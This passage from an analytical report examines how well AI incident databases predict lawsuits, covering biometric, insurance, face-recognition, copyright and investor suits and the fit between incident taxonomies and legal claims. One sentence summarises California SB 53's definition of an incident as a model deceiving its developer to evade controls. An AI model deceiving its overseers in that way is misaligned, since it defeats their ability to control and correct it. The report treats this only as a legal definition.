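After the change, the maximum was $1,000 per worker. For a firm with 50 workers, the total fell from $125 million to $50,000, which may not cover the cost of a contested class action. Courts could award less, so few cases were ever worth the maximum, but the threat of it raised settlements. Judges disagreed at first over whether the limit applied to suits already pending.

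The amendment does much less for a company that builds one face template for each of a million users, who could claim $1 billion under either rule because there was only one violation each. Forecasters should therefore expect suits against small employers to fall far more than suits against large face recognition companies. They could not infer this from an incident database, because the number of people scanned did not change in August 2024.

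Texas also has a biometric privacy law, but only the state attorney general can enforce it. Texans used the same Facebook feature, and the state filed a single lawsuit, which Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion. Illinois would rank far ahead by number of filings or claimants, but Texas won more than twice as much money.

### Whether audits and studies gave warning

Researchers and regulators had studied all three kinds of harm before the main suits, so testing only incident databases may seem unfair. How useful those studies were as forecasts depends on whether they could be used to predict who would sue and over what.

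Reuters reported in October 2018, more than four years before Mobley sued, that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The report gave employment lawyers good reason to expect discrimination claims. But Amazon had built the tool itself, and nothing in the report suggested that a vendor would be the defendant or that age would produce the first large group of plaintiffs. The EEOC's case against iTutorGroup, filed nine months before Mobley's, was a closer match.

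Mandatory audits came too late to provide early evidence on the age discrimination claim that 15,000 people have joined. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that requires employers using automated hiring tools to publish yearly bias audits. Researchers who checked 391 employers found audits from only 18. Even full compliance would have revealed nothing about the claim, because the law covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age.

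Insurance had better warnings. The health department's inspector general reviewed a sample of prior authorisation requests that large Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in one week of June 2019, and reported in April 2022 that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. The report came out 19 months before Lokken's estate sued and showed that improper denials were common, though it didn't tie them to software. STAT published its first investigation of nH Predict on 13 March 2023, eight months before the suit, naming the tool and the company. Potter dates STAT's exposure of the algorithm to November, the month of the suit, but his own link goes to the March article. ProPublica likewise published an investigation of Cigna in March 2023, and a class action followed in July.

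The plaintiffs' list of sources supports treating the STAT articles as the best signal. As the basis for their allegations, Riebel and colleagues cited STAT, three former naviHealth employees, the Senate investigation and consultations with more than 150 people who believed they had lost coverage because of the tool. The Senate report can't have prompted the suit because it came out afterward. Eight months' warning is enough for an insurer to review a policy at renewal, but it is much shorter than the three years that Autopilot's early crashes gave.

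Older lawsuits were a signal too. Disabled people in Idaho sued the state in 2012 over a formula that had cut their care budgets, and Arkansas faced similar suits a few years later. Mansi and Riedl found that judges often stopped such state systems quickly, while private insurers' tools stayed in use longer, probably partly because governments must usually tell people when they reduce a benefit and let them contest it.

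Some studies gave reason to expect lawsuits that did not follow. In October 2019, researchers showed in *Science* that a widely used program for choosing patients for extra care underestimated how ill Black patients were. The program came from Optum, another part of UnitedHealth. The evidence was stronger than anything STAT had in 2023, but there was no comparable wave of patient suits. Patients the program passed over had lost an offer of extra care that they never knew about, and they had no bills to recover.

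The most precise warnings were about face recognition. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for identifying a person's sex misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested programs that match faces and found that many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. Detroit police arrested Williams three weeks later. He, Parks, Reid and Kimberlee Williams are all Black. The tests showed the type of error and who was likely to be harmed about a year before the first suits, but they couldn't show how often police would make an arrest based on a match.

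Those tests did not help predict lawsuits under BIPA, because a company can owe damages even when its scans are accurate. The statute itself, which had been public for seven years, was the most useful warning of the Facebook suit.

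## Copyright and investor lawsuits: large in court, small in incident databases

US copyright law, like Illinois's biometric law, provides for statutory damages. AI companies copied millions of copyrighted books, songs, photographs and articles to train their models. The resulting suits are the largest group in most counts of AI litigation, but incident databases have few entries about them. The databases have even fewer on shareholder suits over companies' statements about AI, although those suits allege the biggest losses.

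### Copyright's share of the filings

J.S. Held's newest figures cover 468 disputes through September 2026 but don't give a share for each type of claim. Carolino reports only that "legal and intellectual property" is the largest segment, and that label may cover more than copyright. It remains unclear why J.S. Held said in July that copyright made up the majority, when its March figures had implied about 31% for all intellectual property.

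The legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World helps explain the conflict. It counts every US copyright suit against an AI company, even if a court later merges the suit with others. The totals below come from the blog's *Master List of Lawsuits v. AI* (2024), which it keeps updating, and from three later charts: *Updated Master Chart of Copyright, DMCA and Other Claims* (2025), *Latest World Map of Copyright Suits v. AI cos* (2026) and *Latest US Map of Copyright Suits v. AI Companies* (2026). The last row is from the August map.

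| Date | US copyright suits | Added per month since previous row (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 46 | – |
| 16 September 2025 | 51 | 2 |
| 25 December 2025 | 72 | 6 |
| 25 February 2026 | 85 | 6 |
| Mid-June 2026 | 115 | 8 |
| 19 July 2026 | 128 | 12 |
| 29 August 2026 | 138 | 7 |

The blog adds suits in batches, so the monthly rates are rough. The Copyright Alliance, a lobby group for copyright owners, reports fewer new suits. Its *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from July 2026* (Copyright Alliance, 2026) lists five new AI suits, and *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) counts eight.

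The blog's count of copyright suits rose by 43 between Christmas 2025 and mid-June 2026. J.S. Held recorded 73 new AI disputes of every kind in the first half of 2026, so copyright made up about 59% of new suits. It makes up about 30% of all suits to date (138 of roughly 450). The trackers may not count the same cases, but these shares match J.S. Held's two statements well. The firm may have been describing new filings in July and the whole docket in March, which would be a simpler explanation than a change of categories.

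George Washington University's tracker, the GW Ethical Tech Initiative's *DAIL*, is not enough to settle the matter. It has no published total, and it includes disputes over whether an AI can be the author of a work, which have nothing to do with training data. An anonymous post on The AI Beacon sorted DAIL's 49 cases against OpenAI and found that 34 of them, or 69%, included copyright claims. But it lists only three of the eight 2025 suits against OpenAI over self-harm and related injuries. Adding the other five would lower copyright's share to 63%.

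Ryan and colleagues, at the law firm Jones Walker, divide American AI suits into eight types and rank copyright first by both volume and money at stake. The other types are product liability, hiring discrimination, defamation, privacy, challenges to AI laws, cloned voices and likenesses, and misleading statements to investors.

### The Anthropic settlement

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission. He also ruled that fair use did not cover Anthropic's library of more than seven million pirated copies of books. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that this comes to about $3,000 for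 each of more than 482,000 books.

Those books amount to about 7% of the pirated copies. Duplicates did not count, and a book qualified only if it had a standard identifying number and its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office in time. Timely registration is also a condition for statutory damages.

For each work, a court can award between $750 and $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. With 482,000 books, the lowest and highest totals were:

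482,000 × $750 ≈ $362 million

482,000 × $150,000 ≈ $72 billion

The settlement was about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. Anyone with a list of the books could have calculated both limits without data on harm to any author. The range between them is too wide to predict the payment, but it explains why Anthropic might prefer to settle.

Owners claimed 91% of the books in the Bartz v. Anthropic settlement. In a 2019 review of consumer class actions, the Federal Trade Commission found a median claims rate of 9%. Authors and publishers are easier to trace than shoppers, and $3,000 is enough to justify filing a claim. The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Site listed the week of 23 November 2026 as the expected date for the first payments, which would cover about 70% of each award.

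About 350 authors opted out, some of them to sue on their own. Another group, which includes the journalist John Carreyrou, is seeking far more than $3,000 a book. According to Publishers Weekly's *Authors File New Lawsuit Against AI Companies Seeking More Money*, they want the full $150,000 per work from each defendant, or $900,000 per work in total.

Suits became more frequent after Anthropic and the authors suing it announced their settlement in early September 2025. The blog's total had been growing by about two a month, and from mid-September it grew by at least six. The settlement showed other copyright owners and their lawyers that such a case could pay, which raised both *q* and *D* in the earlier formula. The three-year limit for copyright suits may also have mattered, because many of the best-known chatbots appeared in late 2022 and 2023. More companies were also training models,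 so the settlement alone can't be credited with the increase.

### A doctrine in dispute

Uncertainty over fair use encourages lawsuits, because most companies would buy a licence if the law clearly required one, and few copyright owners would sue if it clearly did not. American judges have given reasons to expect either answer.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against the start-up ROSS Intelligence and for Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first American appeal ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. ROSS had trained a legal search engine on about 25,000 memos written using thousands of Westlaw headnotes, the short summaries of legal points printed above a judgment. The court held that this was not fair use, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw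 and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*).

Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling helps copyright owners suing generative AI companies. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. Chatbot makers can reply to Madigan that ROSS's product wrote nothing of its own and only returned passages from court opinions. But chatbots produce text that may replace what publishers sell, so competition could count against their makers too.

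In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a California judge ruled for Meta on training but suggested that such training would usually be unlawful. *AI Copyright* (Contreras, 2026) attributes Meta's win to poor lawyering by the plaintiffs. The biggest remaining test is the group of cases that The New York Times and others brought against OpenAI in New York, where the court is considering whether to decide the main questions without a trial. Outsiders filed 52 briefs in those cases in October, most supporting the copyright owners, according to *Majority of … Amicus Briefs Support Plaintiff Copyright Owners* (Harfield, 2026).

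Anthropic did better in early November, when a judge dismissed music publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. At $150,000 a song, the claims could have been worth $3 billion, and the publishers may amend them and try again. Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2025* (2025) reports that a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians. A German court also ruled against the AI music company Suno in July 2026, according to Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026), but Suno can appeal.

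These rulings make it hard to forecast how much defendants will pay. They matter less for forecasting how many suits are filed, because copyright owners have kept suing after both wins and losses.

### The warnings that came first

Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so lawyers already knew that copying for AI training could lead to a fair-use dispute. They also had a precedent for mass copying. The Authors Guild sued Google in 2005 for scanning millions of library books, and an appeal court ruled in 2015 that Google's search tool was fair use.

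Until 2023, AI researchers commonly revealed whose work they had copied by naming their training data in papers or releasing it for others to use.

| Public signal | Date | Related suit | Date | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-3 paper lists two unnamed book collections | May 2020 | *Tremblay v. OpenAI* | June 2023 | 37 |
| GitHub releases Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public code | June 2021 | *Doe v. GitHub* | November 2022 | 16 |
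| The nonprofit LAION publishes links to 5 billion images | March 2022 | *Andersen v. Stability AI* | January 2023 | 9 |
| Meta's LLaMA paper names the Books3 collection | February 2023 | *Kadrey v. Meta* | July 2023 | 4 |

Meeker's *AI Copyright et al. Litigation Scoreboard* lists *Doe v. GitHub* first among suits over generative AI. If the suits from January to July 2023 count as the first wave, the GPT-3 paper gave about two and a half to three years' warning, much like Autopilot's early crashes. But it didn't identify the books OpenAI had used. Meta's paper came only months before the suit against Meta but was far more specific. It named Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that authors could check for their own titles. The Atlantic made that easy in September 2023 by publishing a searchable version.

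A search like this removes most of the obstacles that stop an injured person from suing. The author learns that the book was copied and which company copied it, and registration records prove who owns the book.

Many of the owners also had organisations and lawyers ready. In June 2026 a coalition of newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft (Bryant, 2026, *OpenAI and Microsoft Sued for Mass Copyright Infringement by News Publisher Coalition*). Copyhype (2026) puts the coalition at nearly 400 local papers and notes that Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, founded their law firm earlier that year.

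Predicting lawsuits from lists of training data would still have produced false alarms. The GPT-3 paper also lists Wikipedia, whose contributors license their text for free reuse and have not become a major group of plaintiffs. A forecaster would have needed to know as well who owned registered works and could afford to sue.

The training-data lists were also a poor guide to which claims would lead to large payments. A reader in 2022 would have expected those payments to be for training, but Judge Alsup found that training was fair use, and Anthropic paid over pirated copies. Anthropic had never published a list of those copies, and the authors who sued learned the extent of the downloading only through the case. Companies also began to disclose less. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the training data, so the best early signal weakened as lawsuits multiplied.

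### What the incident databases hold

AIID has few entries on copyrighted training data. Three, numbered consecutively just below 1,000, concern The New York Times's suit, Meta's use of Books3, and the pirate library LibGen. Judging by their numbers, editors probably created them around March 2025, more than a year after the Times sued, so AIID gave no warning of these cases. Even if it had an entry for each of the 138 American copyright suits, those entries would make up less than 8% of its roughly 1,800 incident numbers.

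This follows from what AIID collects. Its editors look for cases where an AI system allegedly played a part in harming, or nearly harming, people, property or the environment. An unpaid licence fee doesn't fit that description well, and the copying happens before there is a finished system that could injure anyone. One entry can also cover any number of victims, so all 482,000 books in the Anthropic settlement would need only one.

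The OECD's definition of an incident expressly includes breaches of intellectual property rights, so AIM should hold many more such entries, but its headline total doesn't separate them. AIM can also count a story again when it returns to the news. Alsup's ruling in June 2025, the settlement that September and its approval in July 2026 could each become an incident, so a count of AIM's copyright entries would partly measure court news.

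AIAAIC accepts controversies, so a disputed dataset can qualify before anybody sues. In principle, that makes it the most useful of the three databases for predicting copyright suits. But its volunteers work from public reports, and a report on Books3 would have added nothing for a forecaster who had read Meta's paper. No published count compares training-data entries across the three databases. Anyone attempting one would have to decide whether to include images and songs that AI systems generate in an artist's style, which raise a separate dispute about outputs.

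### Investors and their losses

Copyright suits have also led to shareholder suits. Two of the 13 cases the blog added between mid-June and mid-July 2026 name Adobe's Shantanu Narayen and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, which suggests investors are trying to hold executives responsible for how their companies obtained training data.

Most investor suits start with a fall in the share price. Shareholders allege that the company hid or misstated something, that the price dropped when the truth came out, and that everyone who bought shares in the meantime overpaid. J.S. Held distinguishes companies that exaggerate what their AI can do, known as AI washing, from companies that play down the damage AI is doing to their business. In June 2025 investors sued Apple over its promises of a more capable Siri, and sued Reddit over its statements about how Google's AI search summaries affected its traffic.

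The Reddit case involves no incident for a database to record, because Google's AI worked as intended and nobody was injured or denied a service. A better AI product can lead to more of these suits, because it takes more business from other companies.

Investors filed 121 securities class actions in the first half of 2026, 30% more than in the previous six months, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026). Fifteen of the suits were AI-related, and they accounted for $385 billion, or 73%, of the total disclosure dollar loss, which is the fall in companies' market value at the end of the periods covered by the suits.

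This measure depends heavily on the size of the company. If a firm worth $3 trillion loses 10% of its value, the suit adds $300 billion to the total. If a firm worth $1 billion loses half its value, the suit adds only $500 million, although shareholders lost a much larger share of their investment. Cornerstone also measures the fall in market value from its peak during the period covered by the suit. By that measure, five of the 17 largest filings were AI-related, and they made up 80% of the group's losses. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor who commented on the figures, said that "a small number of high-impact matters" can influence trends.

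Without the AI cases, the total for the half-year would have been $144 billion. The reported rise of 77% implies that the previous half-year's total, including AI cases, was about $299 billion. AI cases therefore account for the whole rise in investor losses but only a modest part of the general increase in the number of suits. Forecasting that AI suits will again account for most investor losses largely amounts to predicting that a few very large companies will disappoint the market.

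Investor suits are foreseeable for some of the same reasons as copyright suits. Trading records show who the potential plaintiffs are, and specialist law firms look for price falls and advertise for clients within days. Investors, unlike copyright owners, rely on settled law, so a forecaster can focus on what companies say about AI and how their shares react. Regulators gave an early signal in March 2024, when the Securities and Exchange Commission penalised two investment advisers for false claims about their use of AI. Cornerstone counted seven AI-related class actions in 2023 and 15 in 2024, and its latest figures imply about 16 in 2025. The price fall usually comes only weeks or months before the suit.

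The ranking by money also depends on the measure. Ryan and colleagues rank copyright first for money at stake, but even the $72 billion maximum in the Anthropic case is less than a fifth of the $385 billion that investors allege. The two sums aren't directly comparable, though, because a court could have awarded the $72 billion but not the $385 billion.

Ranking by payments could reverse the order again. Investors in the 15 suits would need to recover only about 0.4% of their alleged losses to match what Anthropic agreed to pay. Cornerstone put the median securities settlement in 2024 at $14 million, and 15 settlements of that size would total $210 million, about a seventh of Anthropic's. The largest suits could settle for much more than the median or be dismissed with no payment.

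## How incident categories match legal claims

Incident databases match copyright and investor suits poorly, partly because of the definitions that determine what is counted, and partly because of the taxonomies that analysts use to sort incidents into categories. The people who wrote these definitions and taxonomies mainly wanted to prevent harm, and few of the categories correspond to a cause of action.

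### What counts as an incident

Experts had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The two differences between definitions that matter most to a forecaster are whether they count near misses and whether they include intangible harms, such as a loss of privacy.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) covers any "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. Its editors record allegations without judging whether they are true. Two years after the database launched, they had a backlog of reports about risks that had not yet led to harm or near harm, so AIID began to treat such risks separately, as "issues" (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*).

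The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) counts an event as an incident only if it leads to harm, and classes near misses as hazards. Its list of harms includes injury, damage, and breaches of laws that protect human, labour and intellectual property rights. AIAAIC accepts events that cause or could cause harm, but they must be "sudden" and public, which fits a crash better than a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot.

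*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares these definitions with the narrower ones in recent laws that trigger a duty to report. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law on fundamental rights. California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most advanced models, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

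| Definition | Near misses | Intangible harm | Covers false refund advice from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID: incident | Yes | Yes, in practice | Yes |
| OECD: incident | No, counted as hazards | Yes, including breaches of certain rights | Yes |
| AIAAIC: incident | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | No | Only breaches of fundamental-rights law | No |
| SB 53: critical safety incident | Only a model's deception of its developer | No | No |

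Near misses are useful to safety engineers, but a negligence claim normally requires actual harm. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) created an early taxonomy for the AI Incident Database (AIID), with a field for whether harm had occurred. The database lists 41 incidents as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. A forecaster who treated all 100 as potential lawsuits would have overcounted by at least 15 and perhaps by as many as 59.

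Conduct can also give rise to a legal claim even if a database wouldn't record it as an incident. For example, a face scan can break Illinois's biometric law, but AIID's definition of an incident doesn't clearly cover such a scan. The OECD's definition might, as a breach of a right.

### One wrong answer, five classifications

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay for its chatbot's false refund terms. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling after a death in the family, on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel.

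Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for the discount on 17 November. Air Canada refused, although an employee admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Moffatt then filed a claim with the tribunal, an online body in British Columbia that handles small claims. On 14 February 2024 it ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

Neither database gave any warning of the claim. The OECD monitor's entry, *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024), is dated the day after the ruling. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 639* carries the date of the chatbot conversation, but its number suggests that editors created it around the time of the ruling or later.

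Analysts could classify the event in at least five ways:

| Taxonomy | What it sorts | Moffatt's case |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, Methods and Failures | The system's purpose, its technology and the technical cause of failure | Answering customers' questions; technology and cause unknown |
| MIT's causal taxonomy | Who or what caused the harm, whether intentionally, and when | An AI system, unintentionally, after deployment |
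| CSET AI Harm Framework | The type of harm, and whether it occurred or may occur | Financial loss that occurred |
| MIT's domain taxonomy | Seven areas of risk | Misinformation |
| CSET's harm mechanisms | Six ways in which AI use leads to harm | AI failure |

The AI Incident Database shows only a machine-assigned MIT classification for this incident, "false or misleading information". The other rows apply each taxonomy's definitions to the tribunal's account. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy lets analysts mark a label as "known" or "potential", but even a potential cause would be a guess here, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot.

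Sidhu and colleagues group MIT's seven domains with the taxonomies of harm. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, objects that the domains classify risks and have no specific categories for physical harm, financial loss or property damage. This is a serious gap for a lawyer, since the label "misinformation" doesn't show whether anyone lost money. Mylius therefore added ten categories of harm, adapted from CSET's, to the tool he built to classify AIID's entries. CSET's framework, described in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, is meant for analysts to customise for their own data.

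*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) derives six mechanisms from more than 200 AIID incidents. Three are intentional: systems designed to harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, in which a system works as intended but harms people because of where or how an organisation uses it.

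When Hoffmann tested the scheme on a random sample of 200 incidents, AI failure was the most common mechanism, with 89. The category is too broad to predict a type of lawsuit. Her examples include wrongful arrests after face recognition errors, fatal crashes of cars with driver assistance, and the Arkansas formula that cut disabled people's care. Victims would sue under civil rights, product liability and public benefits law, respectively. Her example of integration harm is scheduling software that gave Starbucks workers unstable hours at short notice. Such scheduling is legal in most American cities, but New York City requires fast-food chains to give workers their schedules two weeks in advance, so the software could lead to a claim there.

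### What a lawyer would need to know

Moffatt's case could support several causes of action. The tribunal decided it as negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies and loses money. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, hadn't used the term. A breach of contract claim might also have worked if the chatbot's answer had become part of the terms of sale. Many Canadian provinces and American states have statutes against misleading consumers. Fraud would have been much harder to prove, because Moffatt would have had to show that Air Canada knew the answer was false or didn't care. A customer who received the same answer after the employee's admission in February 2023 would have had a better chance of proving it.

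To choose among these claims, a lawyer needs to know who the defendant is, what duty it owed, what loss the client can prove and which jurisdiction's law applies, but the taxonomies provide little of this information.

AIID comes closest to identifying the defendant, because its entries name the alleged developer and deployer. CSET's early taxonomy also had a field for the party responsible for the system. But these fields identify who ran the software, which may not be who is liable. AIID lists Air Canada as both developer and deployer, but if another company had built the chatbot, Moffatt might have had a second defendant, as rejected job applicants do in Workday. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Barry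 Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a legal commentary, describes the ruling as an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate because Moffatt was its customer. A passer-by who read the same answer on Moffatt's phone would have had a weaker claim. The taxonomies don't record the relationship between the parties or whether the victim had good reason to rely on the system. The tribunal found that Moffatt had good reason to rely on the chatbot, since customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another.

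**The loss.** Moffatt claimed C$880, but the tribunal recalculated what the discounted tickets would have cost with taxes and charges:

C$1,630.36 − C$979.48 = C$650.88

The Harm Framework would record this as financial loss, and Mylius's tool would add a severity rating, but neither shows whether a case is worth bringing. Under the earlier formula, a lawyer's fee would have exceeded any likely award. Moffatt could sue only because the tribunal charged C$125 and required no lawyer. If the chatbot had misled a thousand passengers in the same way, databases could still have recorded only one incident. Sidhu and colleagues say that how to count a recurring failure is an open problem.

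An incident entry may show where an event happened, but not which law applies or what that law allows. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the US Supreme Court held that federal law bars passengers from using state consumer-protection statutes to challenge an airline's fares and benefits, but lets them sue over promises the airline itself made. An American in Moffatt's position would therefore probably have had only a contract claim, which would have depended on whether the chatbot's answer counted as a promise by the airline.

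As with the Garcia ruling, the OECD monitor's automatic summary misreports the decision as confirming a direct link between an AI malfunction and Moffatt's loss. The tribunal blamed the airline for not ensuring accuracy and never asked why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. The ruling doesn't use the term "artificial intelligence", so a keyword search for AI cases would miss it.

### What federal judges write about

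Searches of that kind produced the most detailed comparison of recorded incidents with court cases. For *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) searched the US government's public archive for federal court opinions, in which judges explain their reasoning. The last search, on 25 April 2026, found 727 opinions with "artificial intelligence" in the first ten pages. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central, leaving 559 from 2006 to 2026.

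The team based its categories on a legal scholar's list of the policy problems that AI raises, which it revised in five rounds, reading ten randomly chosen opinions each time. They found no litigation over safety certification and few cases about AI taking jobs, although both were on the original list. GPT-5 then sorted the remaining opinions into the categories. Two people checked 50 of those opinions, and agreement reached a kappa of 0.86. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.

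| Category | Opinions | Share of disputes about AI itself |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 135 | 39% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 25% |
| Data protection | 43 | 13% |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 11% |
| Justice and equity (mainly discrimination) | 22 | 6% |
| Anti-competition | 18 | 5% |
| AI in legal proceedings | 217 | – |

The last category covers cases in which AI was only a tool, typically used to write a document that someone filed. Yu and Hutson's percentages imply 127 opinions in this category, but their text gives 217. The counts for the other six categories match both the percentages and the text, so the shares here are percentages of the 342 opinions in those categories.

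Intellectual property is the largest category, as copyright is in counts of AI suits, but the cases are mostly different. In 57 of the 135 opinions, one owner of an AI system was suing another, often over patents or trade secrets. In 39, an owner was suing a user. Only 29 involved people affected by an AI system suing the company behind it, a group that includes authors and musicians whose work was used as training data. The harmful conduct category is also mixed, and includes both a rail company's reliance on automated track monitoring and a firm's complaint that a client had used its AI service without paying.

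The annual number of AI-related opinions has more than doubled since 2023. Some of that growth probably comes from lawyers and litigants filing AI-written documents, if the yearly count covers the same cases as the total. Companies also now describe more of their products as AI, which brings ordinary business disputes into a keyword search. In 136 of the 342 opinions, the judge didn't specify what kind of AI was involved. The number of opinions also differs from the number of suits, because one long case can produce several opinions and a case that settles early may produce none.

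### Where incidents and opinions diverge

Yu and Hutson compared these categories with AIID's incidents as of 16 March 2026, classified under MIT's domain taxonomy. One person matched the two sets of labels. The percentages imply that the comparison covered 988 incidents. AIID held 1,460 that spring, so about a third were probably missing.

The widest gap was in what the two sets of categories covered. Intellectual property accounted for 28.8% of opinions, according to the published figures, but the closest MIT category, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, contained two incidents (0.2%). AIID has at least three entries on copyrighted training data, so at least one was either labeled differently or missing from the count. Another 261 incidents (26.4%) concerned the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, and 84 (8.5%) concerned disinformation, surveillance and influence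 at scale. Neither group has a clear counterpart among the legal categories.

This comparison overstates how many harmful events AIID misses. A database of harms has no reason to include a patent suit between two makers of AI dashboard cameras, because nobody alleges that the AI hurt someone. If only the 29 suits by affected people counted, intellectual property would make up about 12% of the remaining opinions instead of 39%, which is still far above 0.2%.

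Incident categories and legal claims are also defined differently. In MIT's scheme, a fake sexual image of a real person falls under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, a category with 193 incidents. The victim could sue over harmful conduct, consumer protection, data protection or all three. MIT's privacy category includes leaks of confidential intellectual property, which a court would probably treat as a trade-secret dispute. No fixed table can convert incident categories into legal claims, because one incident can support several claims and different types of incident can lead to the same claim.

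The difference in prevalence between incidents and court opinions was clearest for discrimination. AIID had 147 incidents of unfair treatment or unequal performance across groups, 14.9% of the total, while only 4.7% of opinions were in discrimination cases. Discrimination cases made up 6.4% of the 342 disputes about AI itself, still less than half the share among incidents.

Yu and Hutson attribute this partly to the difficulty of proving that discrimination was intentional. That difficulty is an obstacle in constitutional claims against governments, but it explains less about hiring cases, because federal employment law also allows disparate impact claims, which don't require proof of intent. *Mobley v. Workday* includes such a claim. More hiring cases probably stay out of court because applicants can't see the software.

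Their evidence is stronger on procedural barriers. Companies often ask judges to dismiss a case by arguing that an arbitration clause applies, that the plaintiff has no concrete injury, or that Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what users post. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), an appeals court held that Section 230 barred a suit over recommendations of content linked to terrorism, without deciding whether the algorithm had caused harm.

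Yu and Hutson conclude that court outcomes depend less on where AI causes harm than on which harms existing statutes recognise. Their data show what opinions were about but not who won, so the data support this conclusion only as a claim about which disputes reach a judge. The data also leave out state courts, where many of the chatbot cases are pending.

### Legal consequences in incident records

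Many incident records describe what happened afterwards, which offers another way to link harm with litigation. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) took 9,705 entries from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, each represented by one news article. GPT-5-mini, a language model, listed the responses reported in each article and gave each entry up to five of 32 labels. It found no response to an AI incident in 2,803 entries, and another nine failed for technical reasons, leaving 6,893.

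Legal or regulatory responses appeared in 33.5% to 44.6% of the classified entries, depending on the database. Financial or market responses, such as compensation, settlements and removal from app stores, appeared in 12.6% to 15.8%. The legal group combines regulators with courts and police, but the counts for courts and police are available separately:

| Source | All entries | Classified entries | Court or police response | Share of classified | Share of all |
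|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | 1,200 | 1,127 | 253 | 22% | 21% |
| AIAAIC | 1,478 | 1,218 | 269 | 22% | 18% |
| OECD monitor | 7,027 | 4,548 | 1,113 | 24% | 16% |

About one incident in five has the label, but the share with a civil lawsuit must be lower because the label also covers arrests and prosecutions, including those of criminals who used AI. The figure also doesn't show how often a recorded incident leads to court. Some suits, such as Garcia's case against Character.AI, came before the database entries, and an article about a new lawsuit will naturally mention the suit.

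Other suits are missing because Popchanovska and colleagues used the first article linked to each AIID incident. An article from the week of the first Autopilot deaths could not have mentioned suits that families filed years later, or any settlement. This probably explains part of the gap between legal and financial responses, because defendants usually pay at the end of a case. The figures describe early news coverage, and the true share of incidents that lead to lawsuits could be higher or lower.

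The labels can also describe the wrong event. ChatGPT falsely said a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons, and the entry on his case was labeled as involving a restriction on an AI system. But the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of an unrelated news summary tool.

### How consistently people and models classify

Popchanovska and colleagues had two people label the same 300 entries without seeing each other's choices. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the labels that both chose by all the labels that either chose:

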